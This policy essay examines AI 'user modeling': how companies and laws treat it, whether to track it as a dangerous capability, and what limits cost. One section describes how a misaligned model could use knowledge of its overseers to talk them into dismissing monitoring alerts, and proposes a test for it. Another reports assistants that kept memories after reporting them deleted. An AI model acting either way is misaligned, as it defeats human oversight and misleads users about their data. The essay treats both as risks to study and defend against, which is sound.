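Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

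Anthropic instead restricts manipulation through Claude's constitution, a document it uses in training to describe how Claude should behave. The January 2026 version prohibits Claude from influencing people through techniques that exploit their psychological weaknesses. It also bars businesses that build products on Claude from turning it against their users' basic interests. These rules apply however much Claude knows about someone, but they work only if training makes Claude follow them.

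Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. Its most relevant policy concerns advertising. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose ads, which limits one use of a user model but still lets Meta profit from the rest of it. The change initially excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea.

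xAI does test for harmful manipulation, but with a very simple game. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok had 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret word without saying the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities did not pose a significant risk.

The game provides little support for that conclusion because its target was a small version of Grok 3, not a person. Moore and colleagues' persuasion game showed that a model can do badly against a program and much better against people.

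Two other results in xAI's report are more relevant to user modeling, although xAI lists neither under manipulation. In one test, xAI gave Grok 4.20 pairs of conversations that differed only in what the user believed, for example about whether aliens exist. The replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs, about the same as for Grok 4. In another test, with instructions that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to better obedience to instructions. That obedience would help an operator who wanted to exploit users, even if Grok were poor at word games.

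### European rules on manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This duty took effect on August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1 of its safety chapter describes harmful manipulation as distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The appendix highlights long conversations and influence that people can't detect.

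The Code therefore comes closer to covering user modeling than any of the company frameworks. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation also refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior", but it doesn't mention personalized targeting. Even under the Code, a company could assess manipulation without measuring how well its model understands people. Google DeepMind's experiments didn't measure that, but they would probably still count as an assessment of the risk.

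The Code also expects companies to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to define none for manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on manipulation, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but it must show in some other way that it meets them.

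Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI. It has applied since February 2, 2025, and since August 2025 violations have carried a maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. One clause bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Another bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

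Suppose a company's chatbot frightens anxious customers into buying insurance. An anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but the list of vulnerabilities doesn't include an anxious temperament or a moment of panic. The clause on manipulative techniques could still apply if the cost of unnecessary insurance counts as significant harm.

The clause could apply to the chatbot's owner even if nobody had planned this. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission explained that it can cover a system that learns manipulative techniques during training, for instance because they earn better human feedback. Something very similar happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

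Neither clause limits what a system may infer. Article 5 does ban inferring people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. An employer's chatbot that detected stress from the wording of an employee's messages would not break this rule, though data-protection law would still apply.

### Inferences as personal data

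The GDPR has applied in the EU since May 2018 and regulates profiling, which closely resembles user modeling. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, preferences or behavior. A company needs a legal basis for profiling. People can request a copy of their data, as Dash and colleagues' participants did with their ChatGPT memories, and they can refuse profiling for direct marketing at any time.

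Data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation have stronger protection, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use them. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian requirement to publish the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a stored inference that someone has diabetes would be health data even if it came only from the person's request for a hotel room with a refrigerator.

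These rights are hard to use against unrecorded inferences that a model makes during a conversation, because the person has nothing to inspect or correct. The GDPR also doesn't regulate how good a model is at inference, so two companies that receive the same ten messages start with the same duties, even if one company's model can deduce far more from them.

Regulators have used the GDPR against chatbot companies. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and not checking users' ages. The case was not about whether Replika had manipulated anyone.

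The EU restricts microtargeting most directly in political advertising. Since October 2025, advertisers may target political ads online only with data that people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for that purpose. They may never use profiling based on sensitive data. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. The rules would generally not cover an AI assistant's ordinary answers about politics, because those answers are not advertising.

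California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, defines personal information to include inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the business produced them itself. The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers information that the business collected from the person, which may not include the inferences it made. People can also limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but only if the business processes it to infer things about them.

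### Other American rules

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The act covers weapons, loss of control, and serious crimes and cyberattacks by AI systems acting without meaningful human oversight. It does not list manipulation, so OpenAI's section on manipulation mainly addresses the European rules.

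Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. This law is narrower than the EU's law on manipulation because it requires intent. It would probably not apply to a company whose assistant had accidentally learned to encourage drug use.

Laws regulating companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or other personal relationships, took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The system has to recognize from the conversation that a user may be suicidal, so the laws require a small amount of user modeling. A strict limit on inferring mental health could make these laws impossible to obey.

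The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include exploiting users through a chatbot, but it would have to prove each case. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google's parent company, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they use what people reveal in conversation. It issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

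### What each instrument restricts

In this table, "data" includes inferences about a person, and "use" means what a company or its model may do with them.

| Instrument | Measures user modeling? | Restricts the data? | Restricts the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frameworks | No | No | Partly, through monitoring for misuse |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No, it measures changes in belief and behavior | No | Requires safeguards above a threshold |
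| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | No | No | Yes, it rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses |
| Meta's advertising policy | No | No | Excludes sensitive conversations from ad targeting |
| xAI's manipulation test | No, it measures success in a word game | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but companies must assess personalized targeting as part of manipulation | No | Requires companies to reduce unacceptable risks |
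| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | Bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and school | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| GDPR | No | Yes | Partly, for example in direct marketing |
| EU political advertising rules | No | Yes, for targeting political ads | Yes, for political ads |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | No | Partly, through rights to see and delete data | Partly, for sensitive information |
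| California's frontier AI act | No | No | Not for manipulation |
| Texas's AI law | No | No | Bans intentional encouragement of self-harm, violence or crime |
| New York and California chatbot laws | No, but systems must recognize suicidal thoughts | No | Require a response to suicidal thoughts |

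## Should companies track user modeling as a dangerous capability?

A company that tracked user modeling as it tracks cyber capabilities would test how well each new model can infer people's desires and weaknesses, and require safeguards once a model reached a set level. It could instead test only for manipulation, or leave the matter to product rules and the law. OpenAI's five published criteria for deciding which capabilities to track are useful for comparing these options. User modeling easily meets some of the criteria, but nobody has shown that a test of it would predict severe harm.

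### Three positions

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for thresholds on user modeling, so the case for them has to draw on arguments about related subjects. The closest is the essay *Language Models Model Us*, which points out that a deceiver needs a good idea of what the listener believes, because an unbelievable claim loses the listener's trust. A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, could therefore deceive people better if it could infer more about them. Testing for this ability might warn a company before a model can manipulate people successfully.

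In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen argues that most safety tests examine a model by itself, but the risks of personalization come from combining the model with what it has collected about someone. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and wrote the essay for the newsletter of Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Bogen wants AI policy to treat personalization as a subject of its own but does not propose a threshold. Toner's introduction adds that nobody seems on track to reduce the resulting harms, or even to understand them.

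Google DeepMind tracks only how far a model changes beliefs and behavior. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that when asked how it would limit the danger, the company pointed to new tests with human participants. Its framework doesn't explain why it leaves out user modeling, but a defender could argue that a test of outcomes already includes the user model's effect. The company also found that success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another, as King reports, so a single score for understanding people might predict harm poorly in any one domain. However, a test of outcomes captures the user model's full effect only if the model has the information a real manipulator would have, and Google DeepMind's experiments gave Gemini no profiles.

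The third position is to leave user modeling to product policy, privacy law and consumer protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a similar view of persuasion, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would keep studying how its models persuade and relate to people, including their effect on emotional well-being. It also supports standards and state laws for labeling where AI-generated content came from. Such labels may help against propaganda, but they don't help someone who already knows they are talking to an assistant.

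OpenAI didn't discuss user modeling, but someone extending its argument to that ability could say that privacy law already governs the data, consumer law can punish exploitation, and companies can decide what their assistants remember. Bogen doubts that this is enough, because companies are under pressure to make money from personal data and American consumer regulators have lost much of their power. Product controls can also be unreliable. Bogen's team found that some systems kept a memory after reporting it deleted and disclosed this only when pressed, although one reader could not reproduce this with ChatGPT.

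### Reactions to OpenAI's 2025 decision

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it scored before and after adding safety measures. It dropped the category two months later. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts disagreed about the new framework.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those who know little about AI. Her objection is the most relevant to user modeling, which could help a system find such people.

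An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the decision. The researcher said that relying on OpenAI's terms of service seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than helping someone build a weapon. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, saying that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its existing usage rules.

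Zvi Mowshowitz objected that society could not respond effectively to a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. A company should also begin tracking a risk long before it becomes serious, which is the purpose of a preparedness framework. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the new document as clearer than the old one but criticized it for not specifying how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Adding a category for user modeling would achieve little if the company could easily declare its safeguards sufficient.

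OpenAI hasn't signaled a change of mind. When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the next changes to the framework, it discusses monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion.

### Applying OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
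| Plausible | "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm", and frontier AI must enable it |
| Measurable | Tests can "measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe | "a plausible threat model within the capability area that would create severe harm" |
| Net new | "The outcome cannot currently be realized as described" with the tools of about 2021 |
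| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harms must be "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" |

Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

**Plausible.** User modeling probably meets this criterion. A foreign intelligence service could use a model to find out which defense officials are in debt, then offer them money for military secrets. It might not need the officials' conversations with an assistant, since *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models with web access can infer demographics from public profiles. The best objection is that finding the debt is only one step, which spies managed long before AI, but a model could examine far more people than human analysts could.

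How accurately a model infers facts about people and predicts their reactions is **measurable**, but the results should also closely track the potential for severe harm, which is a harder requirement to meet. OpenAI's o3 persuaded people in Moore and colleagues' game without learning much about them, so a model with a low score could still be dangerous. A model with a high score might be no more persuasive than others, because extra personal information has usually added little to persuasion.

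The particular problem with tracking user modeling as a dangerous capability is that nobody has shown that models with higher scores do more harm. The general lack of good tests is not a strong objection, because it also affects other dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists psychological manipulation with cyber and biological abilities among the capabilities to assess, but warns that current tests can't rule out any given harmful capability.

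Researchers could check this by scoring ten models for user-modeling depth and measuring how much a profile adds to each one's persuasiveness. Detecting a one-point effect takes about 9,800 people per group, so ten models with two groups each would need 196,000 people and cost about $1.3 million at the rates in the earlier example. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.63 between the scores and the effects would not be statistically significant. Until someone runs this study, user modeling doesn't clearly meet this criterion.

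Small losses could add up to **severe** harm as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it. If an assistant had a billion users and cost each of them $200, the total would be $200 billion. If it harmed only the most susceptible 2%, each would have to lose $10,000 to reach the same total. The framework's definition doesn't require the damage to come from a single incident, though the $1 billion example in OpenAI's newer governance framework does.

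But the user model would be responsible for only part of that loss. In the British political experiments, personal information increased persuasion by about 5%. If user modeling accounted for 5% of the $200 billion, it would be responsible for $10 billion, well below OpenAI's threshold. The share could be much larger for people with serious vulnerabilities, whom the experiments didn't study. The criterion requires only a plausible threat model, so user modeling arguably meets it, though more because of rare cases such as espionage than because of ordinary overspending.

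Under its "net new" criterion, OpenAI compares outcomes with what was possible before frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The best argument that user modeling meets this criterion is cost. At the prices in Staab and colleagues' 2023 study, paying people to profile 10 million Reddit users would cost about $43 million, while using GPT-4 would cost less than $400,000. A small criminal group might be able to afford only the second. A language model can also write each person a different message, which older advertising systems could not do.

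On the other hand, companies were already exploiting personal data at enormous scale in 2021. Toner recalls that Facebook used data to identify when people felt worthless or vulnerable and sold this information to advertisers. Even Bogen says that many of the likely harms are not especially new. OpenAI's criterion concerns the outcome and not the technology, so cheaper profiling doesn't meet it if the same frauds and purchases happen as before. User modeling meets the criterion only if its low cost lets someone do severe harm that they couldn't have done otherwise.

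**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Many of the harms are gradual and can be remedied. A company can refund an insurance policy or withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The persuasive effect of a conversation also tends to fade, and in the British experiments more than half of it had faded after a month. This fits Google DeepMind's view that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself.

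Mowshowitz argues that this criterion, which Meta proposed first, is the only technical reason for excluding persuasion, and that it fails for this risk. Persuaded people may not want the effect undone, and may persuade others to leave it alone. A very persuasive model could even convince people that it was not very persuasive. The argument is strongest for models much more persuasive than those in the experiments, although Mowshowitz thinks the problem begins well below that level.

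A slow harm is easier to correct only if someone notices it, and a customer who never learns that a policy was unnecessary won't ask for a refund. Some rarer harms, such as the loss of a military secret, are irreversible. User modeling therefore meets this criterion in some cases but not in most.

On this reading, user modeling doesn't yet qualify as one of OpenAI's tracked categories, mainly because no test has a known link to severe harm. OpenAI also has a lower tier, Research Categories, for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and for abilities that do little direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other risks. Both descriptions fit user modeling. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories and to publish summaries where feasible. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's o3 model recommended adding persuasion to this tier.

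### Comparison with biological and cyber capabilities

Thresholds work best when a company can say what a dangerous model would be able to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers can check whether such an attack works. A model's understanding of people has no equivalent point at which it becomes dangerous, since even rough guesses can help someone choose targets among millions.

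The harms also differ in how quickly a defender would have to respond. Google DeepMind justifies its security level for biological and similar weapons by the difficulty of building defenses against some of them, while it expects automated defenses to help against cyberattacks. A single attack of either kind could still cause severe damage before anyone understood what had happened, whereas millions of small manipulations would usually leave more time. That extra time is a good reason to accept less burdensome safeguards against manipulation, but not to avoid measuring it, since people can use the time only if they know that harm is occurring.

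Crossing a threshold can delay training and require a lot of extra computing power. After a security incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the critical cyber level, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Such measures may be reasonable for a model that can attack protected systems, but they would be hard to justify for every model that can tell when a user is anxious.

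#### An ability that assistants need

An assistant has to understand its users to keep them safe. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) proposes testing whether advice is safe for particular people, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities. For example, a strict diet could be suitable for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An assistant that couldn't tell these users apart would score well on a test that rewards limited user modeling, but it would give worse advice.

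User modeling also affects whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Holmov and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests less often when the models' internal representation of the user's intent was altered. Models therefore seem to use their picture of the user partly to recognize people who want to do harm, so reducing this ability could make some attacks easier.

User modeling might also be difficult to remove. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) found that commercial models refuse to reason openly from a user's demographics but still act on demographics they infer from context. A company could teach a model to refuse a question such as "As a woman, what career can I do?" without stopping gender from affecting its career advice. Refusals are therefore poor evidence that a model isn't inferring a user's demographics.

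Companies can track an ability as dangerous even if assistants need it. Biological knowledge can help find cures, and the skills used to attack computers are also useful for defending them. OpenAI says that reducing risk usually doesn't require reducing capability. But while a company can refuse requests for help with dangerous biology without affecting most users, it can't handle user modeling the same way, because assistants use it in ordinary conversations about food, work and health. The comparison therefore supports measuring user modeling more than making models worse at it.

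#### When the provider causes the harm

OpenAI's framework describes safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. An assistant that accidentally learned to exploit its users might count as misaligned. The company can train a model to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse, and give sensitive abilities only to trusted customers. None of these safeguards would stop the company from deliberately using its own user models to increase sales. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still divides the dangers of released models into misuse and misalignment.

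Google DeepMind considers misuse by insiders but thinks background checks and access restrictions are sufficient for now. Those controls might stop a rogue employee from spying on users, but not a business strategy that the company's leaders approved. Bogen explains that a provider might adopt such a strategy because personalization makes it harder for users to switch to a competitor, and because companies that need money for computing power will look for ways to profit from the data. Avoiding advertisements wouldn't remove this incentive.

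Biological and cyber risks can also create a conflict of interest, since safeguards cost money. But a company doesn't normally earn more when its customers build weapons, whereas it might earn more when its assistant exploits them. A threshold that the company sets, tests and enforces therefore offers less protection against exploitation. The GovAI commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment and saying little about when outside experts would take part. Consumer law and independent audits are more promising than an internal capability threshold for addressing harm by the provider, so this part of the comparison favors the third position.

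### Cases that could be severe

Bogen warns that foreign adversaries could use personal details from AI assistants for blackmail or espionage. If an adversary had already chosen one official and stolen that person's chats, human analysts could read them, so better user modeling might add little. It would help more with finding a target among many people.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 government employees are open to blackmail. A model finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is 4,995 people. Fewer than 2% of the people it flags are open to blackmail, so it is very unreliable for judging any individual. Yet spies using it would have only 5,085 people to investigate, about a twentieth of the workforce. This makes it hard to set an accuracy threshold, because even an inaccurate model could save spies most of the work. Protecting the data would help more than waiting for models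 to become more accurate.

Mass fraud would require many more victims. If each victim lost $2,000, $1 billion in losses would require 500,000 victims, and $200 billion would require 100 million. A gang that fooled one person in 10,000 would have to contact 5 billion people to find 500,000 victims, but only 500 million if tailored messages fooled one in 1,000. None of the persuasion experiments found a gain close to tenfold, but none of them tested fraud. A cheap model that could hold millions of believable conversations might be more dangerous than one that understood each victim slightly better.

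A misaligned model with detailed information about its overseers is a more unusual case. AI companies use their own models internally, where a model might process years of an employee's messages, code reviews and decisions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies report how well such models can shift human judgments, especially on decisions that affect safety.

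User modeling could make OpenAI's monitoring less effective. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts employees, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model with information about who was on duty, and which explanations that person usually accepted, could have a better chance of persuading them that the alert was a false alarm. No experiment has yet shown that a model can do this, and OpenAI could reduce the danger by withholding such information from the model or having several people make the decision.

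The average effect of a profile on strangers discussing politics is weak evidence of how user modeling would affect a model's overseers. Overseers are few, the model may have an enormous amount of information about them, and one wrong decision could matter a great deal. A company could test the danger by having employees review proposed changes to a computer system, some with hidden flaws. The model would write a justification for each change, with access to the reviewer's past decisions in half of the cases. If reviewers approved more flawed changes when the model had that record, the company would have direct evidence that user modeling weakened oversight. The test would fit within OpenAI's existing Research Category for models that undermine safeguards.

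### Do small average effects settle the matter?

Opponents of tracking could say that researchers have looked for a large personalization effect and mostly failed to find one. This is a good reason not to impose burdensome safeguards today. But the experiments did not study blackmail, fraud or the oversight of AI, and the effect could be large for a few people even if it is small on average.

The usual reply is that even a small chance of severe harm justifies tracking. A rough calculation shows why this is appealing. Suppose a $1.3 million testing program would prevent one in ten cases of a possible $200 billion harm. The program would be worth its cost if the chance of that harm without it were greater than

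$1.3 million / (0.1 × $200 billion) = 0.0065%

This is about 1 in 15,000. Since nobody can confidently say that the risk is lower, some testing seems worthwhile.

However, the same calculation could justify tracking almost anything. A model's fluency in English might also have a 1 in 15,000 chance of contributing to a $200 billion fraud. A company that tested every such ability would spend less time on risks with clearer evidence, and its staff might ignore warnings if most were false alarms. The figure of one in ten is invented, and a test can prevent harm only if the company acts on the result.

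An argument from tail risk is more persuasive when someone can explain why understanding a person would let an otherwise failed attempt succeed, and can test that explanation. The claim that a model could influence its overseers meets this standard better than the general claim that persuasive AI could be dangerous. If the flawed-change experiment found no effect even when the model had long records of each reviewer's decisions, the case for a threshold would be weaker. If it found a large effect, the company could use the result to set a specific level of performance at which to require safeguards, at least for models it uses internally.

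## What could be limited, and what would it cost?

A limit on user modeling could apply to what a model can infer, what data a company keeps, what an assistant does with an inference, what its training rewards, or who outside the company can see a profile. Each limit has drawbacks, because tutoring, accessibility and the protection of children all depend on some inference about the user. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of some limits, mostly in small tests or with simulated users.

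### Limiting what a model can infer

A developer could train a model to decline certain inferences, such as guessing a stranger's health from their posts, or try to weaken its ability to make them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that weakening this ability would make the model less useful, because the ability depends on the model's general reasoning. The paper's defense, TRACE-RPS, therefore changes the text people publish rather than the model that reads it.

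TRACE rewrites the revealing parts of a text. A small open model reads the text with a question about an attribute of the writer, and the program picks out the words the model weighs most heavily before answering. Another model guesses the attribute and explains its reasoning step by step. An anonymizing model then uses these words and the explanation to rewrite the text, and the cycle repeats up to five times. In one example, a "bloke in Montreal" who loved Bond films became "a person in a city" who loved famous movies, and the guess about the writer's sex changed from male to female.

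RPS leaves the text unchanged and adds a short string to the end that makes a model refuse to profile the writer. A program finds the string by replacing parts of it at random and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". It then repeats the search with "cannot" or "apologize" as the second word, since an answer that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. The search requires the model's probability for each possible next word, so Yan and colleagues used it only on open models.

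The table shows how often each model guessed an attribute correctly from invented comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

| Model | No defense | TRACE | RPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | – | – |

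Accuracy drops from around 50% to below 5% only if the attacker gives up when the model refuses. Someone who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right about 14% of the time. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove suspicious text before profiling, which raised Llama 3.1's accuracy against RPS alone from zero to 33.9%. The added string therefore makes a model refuse but leaves it able to infer.

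Rewriting also makes the text less informative. A language model rated TRACE's rewrites at 87 out of 100 for meaning, readability and accuracy when GPT-4o wrote them, and at 81 when the older GPT-3.5 did. Losing the mention of the Bond films may not matter much in a public comment, but it would spoil a request for similar films.

A model trained to decline sensitive inferences might also refuse harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured such false refusals in models told to adopt a persona. The models refused an average of 14.7% of requests to judge whether text was offensive, but only 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Refusal rates on the offensiveness task ranged from 0% to 87% across models. This evidence is indirect, because the study didn't test models trained to avoid inferences about users. But it suggests that models are more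 likely to refuse harmless tasks when the subject is sensitive, and that some developers avoid this much better than others.

Some forms of help require inference. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has probably added the top numbers and then the bottom ones. A tutor that couldn't infer this could mark the answer wrong but not explain the mistake. Someone who writes that they have given away their belongings and finally feel calm may be planning suicide, and an assistant that never inferred mental states would miss the warning.

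A narrower rule could let a model infer things about its own user but not about strangers. The model could still tutor its user and recognize their distress, but the rule would be easy to evade, because anyone could paste in a stranger's messages and claim to have written them.

### Limiting what companies keep

A company can promise not to store sensitive traits, or to delete data after a set time, but its product may not work that way. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They created accounts for two invented people with 83 personal attributes, including health problems and financial details, and mentioned these in conversation without asking the assistants to remember anything. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in the assistant's visible memory or the assistant later revealed it when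 asked directly. ChatGPT stored 81% of the attributes. Claude stored the fewest, at 31%, but these included all the financial ones.

Users could see only part of this. On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible memory did, and the visible memory in Gemini and Copilot showed none of them. After the researchers deleted all the memories and chats, ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of direct questions correctly and Copilot 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Some correct answers may have been guesses, but ChatGPT also revealed that a user had ulcerative colitis and an approved H-1B work visa, which would be hard to guess. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only two invented people.

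A stray word could also weaken a storage rule. In the original conversations, Claude stored no identifiers such as legal names, email addresses and phone numbers. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that happened to contain a cue such as "remember", Claude stored half of the identifiers.

A company that never stores a diagnosis might still keep enough information to reveal it. In one test, Huang and colleagues deleted the names of sensitive conditions from an assistant's stored records. One tax record, for instance, no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote messages that let a reader identify the sensitive fact on the first guess in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the records named it. An effective ban on storing health information would therefore have to cover ordinary details such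 as purchases, many of which the assistant needs for other reasons.

Users could instead decide what to reveal, if they knew what an assistant was about to store. Dash and colleagues built the Attribution Shield, a tool that uses an open model to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and predict what a message would add to memory. If the prediction is sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests different wording. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. Predicting a note takes less than half a second.

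In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the reworded versions as less revealing than the originals. Human checkers found the new wording as useful as the original in 87% to 91% of cases, depending on how the researchers had adapted the rewording model. The test did not measure whether ChatGPT would still have saved a note about the user. Even after rewording, a question about quitting cannabis suggests that the user smokes it.

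The tool can also remove facts that the answer depends on. In one example, a woman described her weight, her symptoms and a high blood-sugar result, and asked about diabetes. One version of the tool rewrote this as a request to determine whether the user could have diabetes based on their data and symptoms, but left out the data and symptoms themselves.

Storage limits are a particular burden for people with disabilities. A blind user may want every image described, and someone with dyslexia may prefer short paragraphs. If the assistant couldn't store anything about a disability, these users would have to repeat their requests in every conversation. The company could store "describe all images" instead of "is blind", but anyone who read the note could still guess the reason.

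Time limits raise a similar problem, because some facts are useful for much longer than others. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted inferences useful only for a particular task to expire when the task ended. A system can safely forget that someone wanted a quiet restaurant one evening, but it should remember a nut allergy.

### Limiting what an assistant does with an inference

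A company can also let an assistant keep information about its users but restrict how the assistant uses it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, compared this approach with limits on data. A language model played 300 users, whose personal details came from American census surveys. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant. With memory, the assistant's replies were more helpful and more consistent with earlier conversations, but the accumulated record eventually revealed more about the users than it did without memory.

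Memory led users to disclose more because the assistant kept mentioning its assumptions about them. In one case, a user mentioned changing shifts. The assistant treated this as true in a later session, and the user agreed and added a new detail, which was also recorded. About 38% of the replies with memory included something from an earlier session.

Users had no good way to stop the model from inferring things about them. Correcting a wrong assumption reveals the right answer, and refusing to discuss it can be just as informative. For example, simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model's guess moved toward "not covered". This was wrong for users who had insurance but didn't want to talk about it.

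Kaneko and colleagues then tested three remedies with two open models:

- Removing clues from users' messages made the record less revealing, but lost nearly all of the improvement in how well replies fitted earlier conversations.
- Removing clues from the notes before storing them kept most of the gain in helpfulness but lost most of the gain in fit.
- Telling the assistant not to state, assume or ask about a personal attribute unless the user raised it made the record about as revealing as it was without memory. Helpfulness didn't change, and most of the gain in fit remained.

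The limit on use therefore protected users and sacrificed much less than the limits on data. It didn't make the record private, since much could be inferred even from conversations without memory. The researchers also ran a pilot in which eight people used an assistant with and without memory. It supported the finding that memory leads people to reveal more, but it did not test the remedies.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether a limit on use made messages less likely to meet the user's stated needs. Instructing the five models to protect privacy lowered the share of messages that met those needs by only 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The instruction made sensitive facts harder to infer, but having GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer brought no clear further improvement.

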